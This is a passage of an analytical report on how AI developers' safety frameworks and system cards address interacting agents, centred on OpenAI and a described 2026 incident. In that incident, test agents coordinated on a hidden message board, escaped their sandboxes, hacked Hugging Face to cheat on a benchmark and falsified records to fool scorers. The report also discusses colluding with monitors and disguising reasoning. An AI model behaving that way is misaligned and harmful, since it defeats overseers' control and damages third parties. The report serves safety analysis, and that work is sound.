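# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards treat interacting AI agents, 2023 to 2026

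## What safety frameworks and system cards are, and what counts as a multi-agent setting

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Since 2023 these companies have published documents about the dangers of their models. A *frontier safety framework* is a standing policy in which a company names the severe risks it assesses and commits to certain steps when a model reaches set levels of capability. A *system card*, or model card, accompanies a particular model and describes its capabilities, safety tests and known faults. Some companies also write *risk reports*, in which they argue how much risk remains across their models at a given date, after safeguards.

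Developers increasingly run these models as *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps by running code, calling software tools and acting on the results. They often run many agents at once, which instruct one another, check one another's work or compete. Hammond, Chan and colleagues complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (early 2025) that companies still developed and tested AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon be interacting. The purpose of each kind of document strongly affects how far developers have since changed it to address such interactions, and whether their findings about interacting agents can change a decision.

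### How a test result comes to matter

The developer writes all three documents itself. Most frameworks centre on the *capability threshold*, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes an "if-then" structure. If a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm when released without extra protection, then safeguards must meet a set standard before the company deploys the model or trains it further.

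Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model that can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon has reached the level "High", and OpenAI undertakes not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees that decision. The outcome then appears in a system card. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that the group reviewed the test results and found neither model at High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

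A card usually holds much more than the results behind such a finding. For example, a developer might report that its model, when directing other copies of itself, forgets to pass on a safety instruction in 8% of cases. Customers would want to know this, and the company might well fix it. But if no threshold in the framework concerns delegation, the result has no consequence under the framework, and neither would a rate of 80%. This is likely to happen with findings about interacting agents, because many of them concern *propensity*, what a model tends to do, while thresholds mostly concern what it is able to do. A company can still choose to act on such a finding. Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause development when its policy does not require a pause, but outsiders cannot hold a company to an optional step.

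A result can also count by informing a judgement about overall risk, such as the one Anthropic makes in its risk reports. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all publicly deployed models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff experts draft it, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive it. Anthropic acknowledges that the reports share much of their content with system cards, but they add an argument about how capabilities, possible routes to harm and safeguards fit together, and about whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A finding about interacting agents can affect this argument without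 meeting a numerical threshold if it strengthens or weakens a step, such as the claim that monitoring would catch an AI system engaged in sabotage.

Doubts recorded in a system card can lead to a risk report even when a model has not crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a written case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. But in the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. For this reason it had promised, when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

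### From one framework to a dozen

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version before the end of that year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out an agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the text in the policy archive AGORA, they agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would be intolerable. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model or system at all. They also promised to report capabilities and limitations publicly, which is what system cards do.

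METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had frameworks by December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum puts the number at "more than a dozen". The counts probably differ partly because of how each group defines a framework, since METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung but leaves them off its list. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it.

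The Seoul phrase "a model or system" leaves room for a threshold that a team of agents crosses although no member would cross it alone. Practice has been narrower. The Frontier Model Forum finds consensus on three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Interaction between agents is not a separate domain. This may be reasonable, because the Forum thinks frameworks are most valuable for risks that go beyond what existing tools can handle, are severe and large in scale, have a credible path to harm, and either happen fast or cannot be undone. Two shopping agents that drift into fixing the price of printer ink fall well short of these criteria, but a set of AI monitors that all stay silent while another agent corrupts safety research might meet all of them.

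A separate category for multi-agent risk may also be a poor fit for the problem. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". On that view, a developer should test teams of agents, as well as single agents, against its existing cyberattack or weapons thresholds. A framework without a multi-agent heading could then still cover much of the danger, so headings alone are weak evidence of what a framework covers.

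### Four settings

A multi-agent setting is any situation in which two or more AI agents affect one another's behaviour or results. A thousand customers each using a copy of the same model do not create one if the copies never interact. Hammond and colleagues also exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. By that test, an agent deleting the wrong file is not a multi-agent failure just because another agent assigned the task. However, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that every multi-agent system has the faults of its individual agents as well as cascading and emergent ones, although extra agents can sometimes help to contain a fault.

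The simplest arrangement is an *orchestrator* with *subagents*. One agent divides a task, hands out the parts and assembles the results, usually for one user and often with the same model in every role. All the agents nominally share the same goal, but information can get lost as they pass work to each other. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round how many factual questions about the original the model could still answer from the text. The share fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and changing the style invites changes to the content, so these figures aren't a reliable guide to modern coding agents. Still, information can be lost in the same way whenever agents repeatedly restate each other's work.

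Developers also use copies of a model to grade or monitor one another, because people cannot read everything that agents now produce. This only works if the monitor shares neither the interests nor the blind spots of the agent it watches. In another experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents about how language models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that an AI would do the scoring, and never when told that a human would. This is evidence that a model can treat an AI judge differently from a human one, but it doesn't show how often current models do so.

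Agents can also be peers that share a workspace or a market, with none in charge. Several coding agents may edit the same files, or the pricing agents of rival shops may watch each other's prices. Each agent adapts to the others, and together they may produce a pattern that nobody chose.

The hardest case for a system card is agents run by different users or developers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers deployment across such organisational boundaries and assumes only that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. A single company may be unable to test both sides, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder joint tests. They cite an experiment whose result no developer would have found by testing only its own model. Single models produced deliberately vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a copy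 of Meta's Llama 2 stripped of its safeguards together did so in 43%.

Real products combine these arrangements. A coding service may have an orchestrator, subagents that work in shared files, and a monitor that oversees them all. A good test result on delegation is not evidence of how well the monitor works, let alone of how the service behaves with another party's agent.

### How groups of agents fail

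Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. In their test, two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules, failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. *Conflict* covers any outcome among agents with different goals that could have been better for one of them without making the others worse off, including overfishing and war. When 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake in simulation, even the best model prevented collapse in only 54% of runs. *Collusion* is cooperation that the people affected do not want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 on, margins rose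 by 28% in local markets with two competitors. The driving experiment was designed to produce a failure, and the petrol algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, so these cases show that the failures can happen but not how common they are. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse as models become more capable, because they result from the agents' incentives.

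### Why one agent's failure rate does not settle the matter

Suppose that an orchestrator hands parts of a job to 100 subagents, and that a developer has tested one subagent alone and found that it fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

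Suppose instead that the failures are fully correlated, because all 100 subagents are copies with the same flaw and meet the same trigger. Then there is a 1% chance that all of them fail together and a 99% chance that none does. In both cases, the average number of failures is one and the figure in the system card is 1%.

Whether independent or correlated failures are worse depends on what a failure does. If a single leaked password ruins the job, independence is much worse, at 63% against 1%. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, correlation is worse. A worker and a monitor that each fail independently 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 jobs. If they are copies that fail on exactly the same inputs, both will fail once in 100 jobs, and the monitor will catch none of the worker's failures. Hammond and colleagues think such correlation is likely because a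 few underlying models may come to power most agents.

The single-agent failure rate says little about the failure rate of the group of 100. If each subagent fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from 1%, when all the failures coincide, to 100%, when exactly one subagent fails every time. Even this range assumes that each agent still fails 1% of the time when it works with others, and interaction can change that rate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 such tests, claims that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks between agents cannot be predicted from single-agent evaluations. The arithmetic supports the weaker claim that a developer who wants to know how a group behaves has to test the group or give a reason why its members' failures are unrelated.

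### Four grades of treatment

Developers who notice a multi-agent risk can treat it in very different ways. The table illustrates this with invented sentences about the same danger, that copies of a model might cover for one another.

| Grade | What the developer has done | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Named the risk without reporting a test of it | "Copies of the model that review each other's work may learn to overlook each other's misconduct." |
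| Measured | Reported a test or observation of interacting agents that has no set consequence | "In 12 of 400 trials, a reviewing copy failed to report misconduct that it had noticed." |
| Argued | Used a claim about interacting agents as a step in the case that overall risk is low or high | "Because reviewing copies reported nearly all misconduct, we consider undetected sabotage unlikely." |
| Tracked | Given the risk a category or threshold in the framework, with a consequence fixed in advance | "If reviewing copies conceal misconduct in more than 1% of trials, we will not deploy the model until an independent monitor is in place." |

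The invented trial result of 12 in 400 is 3%, which would block deployment under the last sentence. Under the second sentence, the result would only be reported. The third sentence shows how a company could find the same result reassuring.

The grades describe what follows from a finding, not its quality. A careful experiment in a system card may be more informative than a threshold based on a poor test, and an argued claim may have no measurement behind it. Any developer's framework can qualify for the last grade, whatever name it uses, if the company has committed beforehand to act on the result. The grade is not specific to OpenAI, although OpenAI calls the main risk areas in its framework "Tracked Categories".

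## OpenAI from the GPT-4 system card to the second Preparedness Framework, 2023 to mid-2026

OpenAI acknowledged multi-agent risk nine months before it had a safety framework. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists "Interactions with other systems" as one of twelve kinds of risk that OpenAI had explored.

### Feedback loops and correlated advice

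Much of what OpenAI reported under this heading concerned software tools. A red teamer, an expert who looks for dangerous uses of a model, connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemistry literature, looking up molecules and checking what suppliers sold. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 found alternative compounds that the red teamer could buy. One of the tools used a language model to summarise papers, but the test is evidence of what a model can do with tools, not of how AI agents affect one another.

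OpenAI also recommended testing powerful AI systems in context for harmful feedback loops between systems or between systems and people. It gave algorithmic collusion as one example.

OpenAI also described what it called a novel risk, from many decision-makers relying on the same model. If several banks ask GPT-4 about dangers in the economy, they may get similar answers and make similar decisions, even though the copies of GPT-4 never exchange a message. If every bank then sells the same asset, each sale pushes down the price for the others, which may cause a crisis that more varied advice would have avoided. Elsewhere, the card gave an everyday example of uniform advice. With randomness turned off, GPT-4 always gives the same answer to "What is the best bagel place in New York?", which could entrench businesses that already do well.

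In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI cited outside research on algorithmic collusion but reported no experiment of its own on feedback loops between AI systems or on correlated advice. The closest the card came to a multi-agent test was an evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with early access to the model. ARC ran GPT-4 in a loop in which it could execute code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money, could make more money, set up more copies of itself and become more robust. It found GPT-4 ineffective at this, but it didn't test the final version or a version with extra training for the task. OpenAI reported only the overall result, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 delegated much or how well the copies worked together.

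Meanwhile, OpenAI was already using copies of GPT-4 to judge one another during training. One copy used a written rubric to classify another's response, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as harmful content, and the classification affected the reward the model in training received. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI also had GPT-4 list the errors in its own responses and rewrite those responses, for up to five rounds. OpenAI presented both techniques as ways to make the model safer, and they probably did. They are also multi-agent settings, with the usual danger that copies of a model will miss the same errors.

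### A first framework without interacting agents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, has four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, before and after safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those that scored high or below.

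Neither the feedback loops nor the correlated advice became a risk category, and the December 2023 text contains no passage on AI systems that collude with or influence one another. The persuasion category covered only attempts to convince people. The model autonomy category came closest, since a model would reach its critical level if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, but this threshold does not cover what a population of copies would then do.

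OpenAI did not explain why its framework left out the risks described in the GPT-4 card. It said it chose the four categories by looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. Such tripwires could also detect a dangerous team of agents, but only if OpenAI tested teams. The framework's sample tests measure what one model can do, alone or in helping a person.

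OpenAI also called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive", and its sample scorecard included a row for "unknown unknowns", rated "Low" purely as an illustration. A dedicated team would watch for new kinds of risk and make the case to the Safety Advisory Group for adding them to the list, so a multi-agent risk could become a category through this process.

### How the second framework sorts risks

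The second version, of 15 April 2025, replaced the tripwires with explicit criteria. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
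- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement passed. OpenAI created a second tier with very different commitments, called Research Categories, for five areas that did not pass: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

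| Status | What it means | What OpenAI undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked, High | The capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Apply security controls during development, and sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| Tracked, Critical | The capability opens a new route to severe harm, without precedent | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and halt further development until it has specified them |
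| Research | The capability could contribute to severe harm but fails at least one criterion | Study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible |

As well as single models, the framework covers any "agentic system" that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. OpenAI also undertakes to test models with the best available scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory or helpers. An orchestrator with a hundred subagents could be both a covered system and one of these scaffolds. If such a team could automate cyberattacks that one agent could not, OpenAI would have good grounds to treat the system as High. However, the framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to test teams of agents.

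### What OpenAI promised about collusion

OpenAI mentions collusion once in the April 2025 framework, listing "colluding with oversight models" (AI systems that monitor other AI systems) as an example of undermining safeguards. Its other examples include deception and planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code. Unusually for a framework, the category covers a model's propensity to undermine safeguards as well as its ability to do so.

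Suppose OpenAI uses a copy of a model to monitor its coding agents, and finds that the copy notices but fails to report 5% of planted sabotage. If the model is below High in every tracked category, the framework prescribes only more research. If the model is High in any category, OpenAI's listed response is to require a case for its safeguards that is robust to the discovered behaviour. OpenAI could meet this requirement by switching to a different monitor, or by restricting the agents' permissions enough that they could do little damage unwatched. It would not have to remove the tendency to collude, and no rate of collusion would automatically stop a deployment. The commitment also appears in a column headed "Potential response", which weakens it further.

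This goes beyond acknowledgement because a finding could force OpenAI to rewrite a safety argument, but it falls short of tracking because OpenAI has not said what level of collusion would be unacceptable or promised to test every new model for it.

In the same framework, OpenAI lists effective oversight by AI and people among the claims that could show that a misaligned model is safe to deploy. It suggests testing a monitor by having red teamers train an adversarial agent, or pretend to be one, and measuring how much of the harmful behaviour the monitor detects. The choice matters for collusion, because a monitor that is lenient towards copies of itself might still report a human impostor every time. Only a test with a real copy would then expose the leniency.

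### What the 2026 system cards measured

By April 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 for long tasks such as writing code, researching online and moving between programs. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) doesn't mention subagents in the product. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful setting, runs the same model with parallel computation. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the parallel runs affect one another, so Pro may or may not be a multi-agent system.

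OpenAI noted that an agent cleaning up files in a shared workspace can easily destroy something when users "or even other agents" keep changing them. It therefore trained its agents to undo only their own changes, and reported that GPT-5.5 did this significantly better than GPT-5.4. However, the agents were protecting simulated user work, so the result only suggests how they would treat another agent's files. In a related test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for not overwriting changes planted in its workspace, but 0.44 for both preserving those changes and completing the task correctly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

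In OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work was its own. If several agents shared a folder, that mistake could lead one agent to delete what another had just written.

The most detailed multi-agent measurements in the GPT-5.5 card come from one AI system monitoring another. OpenAI cut off records of real internal coding sessions partway through and had GPT-5.5 continue them. A simulator replaced outside tools so that the agent could not damage anything real. When shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, GPT-5.4 was right only 52.5% of the time, close to chance. An AI monitor then rated the agent's behaviour for misalignment from 0 to 4. It gave a 3 in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and never gave a 4.

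The accuracy of these rates depends on the monitor. It caught 100% of the sabotage in one set of examples and 99.1% in another. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, it gave at least that rating 97.6% of the time, compared with 69% on 63 borderline transcripts.

OpenAI also tested whether the monitor would catch kinds of misconduct that its instructions didn't describe, by deleting the description of each known kind in turn and rerunning the monitor. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably miss most cases of a serious but unfamiliar kind of misconduct unless OpenAI adds the extra monitoring stages it is developing.

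OpenAI treated the low rates as evidence that GPT-5.5 had a low propensity for severe misalignment inside the company. Its argument that the risk was low therefore relied partly on one AI system's reports about another. The detection tests support relying on those reports for familiar kinds of misconduct. They are weaker evidence about collusion, because OpenAI did not report whether the monitor was more lenient towards copies of itself than towards other models. The April 2026 card contains no test of agents colluding, and the only research category it updates is sandbagging.

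An agent can also defeat a monitor without the monitor's cooperation, by disguising the written reasoning that the monitor reads. OpenAI tests for this by telling a model to follow an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases when its reasoning ran to 50,000 characters, slightly less often than its predecessors, which made OpenAI more confident in its monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol then reversed the trend, succeeding in 1.3% of cases at around 5,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word), compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI was still investigating the cause in July 2026. Both rates are low, but monitors would become less dependable if they kept rising.

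OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could find weaknesses in widely used, well-defended software, using a system that could sustain many parallel lines of investigation for days. GPT-5.5 found credible weaknesses but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI counted as evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity but not Critical. OpenAI attributed the failure to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, not to a lack of breadth. If that is right, more agents of the same kind would not have helped much. OpenAI did not report how many agents took part or whether they exchanged findings, so the test is only a partial example of measuring a team against an existing threshold.

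In the July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit SecureBio had observed the model coordinating subagents while planning and carrying out a long scientific task. OpenAI presented this as an observation about capability and gave no failure rate. The card also has a section on undermining safeguards, with outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, so this research category had led to some published testing within fifteen months.

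By then, much of OpenAI's model range met its condition for acting on such findings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in both biology and cybersecurity, and gave the same ratings to a faster model in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and to all three sizes of GPT-5.6. If OpenAI found that one of these models colluded with its monitors, the framework would call for a case that its safeguards would work despite the collusion.

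### Why acknowledgement did not become tracking

OpenAI published its five criteria two years after the GPT-4 card, too late to explain the omission from the first framework. But the criteria explain much of what happened afterwards, because the risks that OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 meet them poorly.

Algorithmic price-fixing is plausible, and researchers can measure it in simulated markets. But it is hardly net new, as the German petrol stations show, and it is usually reversible, since a regulator can ban an algorithm and prices can come down. Leaving it to competition law seems reasonable.

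Correlated advice to banks is a harder case. A financial crisis could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and its effects would be immediate. But the risk is hard to measure, because it depends partly on how many banks use the model, how much they trust it and what they own. Before release, OpenAI could test how similar GPT-4's answers are when different banks ask similar questions, but no test would reveal those other factors. The risk may also not be entirely new, since banks could already rely on similar models and data in 2021.

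OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests how it would answer. It dropped that category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its usage rules and misuse investigations. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond but denied that this excuses OpenAI.

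OpenAI did at least place collusion with monitors in a research category. It generally gives capabilities that status either because they need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or because they cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. The second reason fits collusion well, since a monitor's silence is harmful only if the agent it watches is doing harm.

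## OpenAI's documents after the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing colluded with one another, rather than with a monitor, and attacked a real company. OpenAI has since described the incident in detail and changed much of how it trains and tests models. Most of the changes would restrain any agent, whether it acts alone or in a group, but a few specifically address coordination among agents.

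### The incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. On 8 July, however, some agents set up an improvised message board on a shared internal service, and some got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

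OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and attributed the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models". It did not mention that the agents had communicated with each other, either then or in its updates on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI researchers revealed this on 5 August in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reproduces material from the talk in which agents called their group a "swarm" and one gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

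Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of tasks. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

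OpenAI suspects that its training prepared the agents to communicate without authorisation. It trains frontier models to launch subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI suggests that models generalised from this training to tasks where the tool was unavailable. One agent would leave a note on shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself, and others would find it and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

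The pattern is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, and the independent investigation did not cover the training episodes. Agents might also learn to pool information because pooling earns reward, with or without subagent training. Anderson would find that more worrying. In that case, changing the subagent training would not be enough to stop the behavior.

OpenAI uses monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It had deliberately left off the safeguards it applies to released models, to measure the most that a model could do. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was missing because the company had underestimated the model, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its present monitors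 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Early sightings had no consequence

Staff had noticed agents communicating weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board. The leaders handling the response did not realise that the board existed or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

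OpenAI had therefore observed unplanned coordination, but whether the observations had any effect depended on who happened to see them and how that person interpreted them. A rule that staff must stop any run in which supposedly isolated agents exchange messages would have ended the June run two weeks before the break-in. The rule might not have prevented the attack, since agents in other runs had learned to do the same, but senior staff would probably have learned of the problem much sooner.

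### Which category covered the coordination

The nearest category in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework is undermining safeguards, which OpenAI wrote with collusion with monitors in mind. It also covers agents that communicate despite being isolated, because isolation is a safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI's listed response would be to require a case that its safeguards still work.

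OpenAI might have met that requirement without changing the agents' tendency to coordinate. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that a model tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when run with a released product's instructions and software. A second model, which reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. These results are good evidence that customers were safer than the test suggests, but the harm occurred in an internal test that ran without those protections.

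The tracked cybersecurity category covers the damage the agents did, whether or not they worked together. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The July agents came close to this as a group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group had reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Those milestones mostly concerned cheating the test's scoring system, so they are only indirect evidence about the break-in. They are still a reason to rate teams of agents against the Critical threshold, as the framework already permits.

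System cards offered little warning. In the GPT-5.6 card, SecureBio's observation about subagents concerned only the model's capabilities. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no card was required. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European legal requirements, does in some cases cover risks from internally deployed models circumventing oversight. Whether a prototype under test counts as "deployed" is debatable.

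### Can safe agents make an unsafe group?

Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems cooperate. He argues that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to groups. Agents that each accept correction may resist it as a group, and a group may have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

Sharing discoveries is enough to create such an ability. Suppose that 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way into some system. If they work in isolation, any given agent will almost certainly fail. If they share what they find, every agent gets in as long as at least one succeeds, and the chance of that is

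1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

Copies of a model tend to try the same things, so adding copies helps less than it would if their attempts were independent. In the July attack, however, agents repeatedly built on access that one of them had found and posted for the rest.

Other agents can also change what an agent is willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A test of the first agent alone might well have recorded the pause as good behaviour.

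Some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but they did not stop the attack. Anderson, who drew on the Black Hat talk, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the swarm. OpenAI's fuller account, published the same day as his essay, corrects him on this point but rather strengthens his argument. If a few hundred willing agents are enough for an attack, a model that refuses most of the time is a weak safeguard.

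He calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative because many details were not public, including how much alignment training the models had received. He also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have encouraged agents that were already misbehaving rather than corrupted well-behaved ones.

OpenAI's figures support this second caveat. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. But most of these agents were probably stuck on impossible tasks and already cheating, so the figure is a poor guide to how strongly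 the board would have influenced an agent with a task it could solve.

A simpler explanation is that containment failed. If the sealed environments had held, the agents could neither have communicated nor reached Hugging Face, whatever they had learned in training. I think this is true but incomplete, because the agents got through the barriers partly by sharing ways to reach the internet. A developer that tests its barriers against one agent at a time will overestimate how well they work. Developers also can't seal agents off from one another in the many products that require them to communicate. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that researchers think better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

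### Stronger barriers and more monitors

OpenAI nevertheless put much of its effort into containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes moving frontier training and evaluation into offline environments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out OpenAI's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers do. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

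These measures work the same way on a lone agent and on a member of a group, so OpenAI does not have to recognise coordination to stop it. A tool that OpenAI said in August it was building matters more for groups than for individual agents. It would halt all evaluation jobs for a given task or type of agent at once. Stopping one agent in July would have achieved very little while hundreds of others were still running.

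OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Constantin reported in August that new detectors sample every token a model processes and add roughly 20% to computing costs. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made these detectors mandatory during all reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring: detectors that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

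OpenAI's response to agents colluding with one another includes having more AI systems monitor other AI systems. This is hard to avoid when agents produce tens of thousands of messages in a few days, but it makes collusion between an agent and its monitor, the danger OpenAI named in 2025, more important. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family.

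Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had successfully made small falsifications to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may concern different records, but anyone relying on the new monitoring would want to know which records each one covers.

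### Remedies for coordination itself

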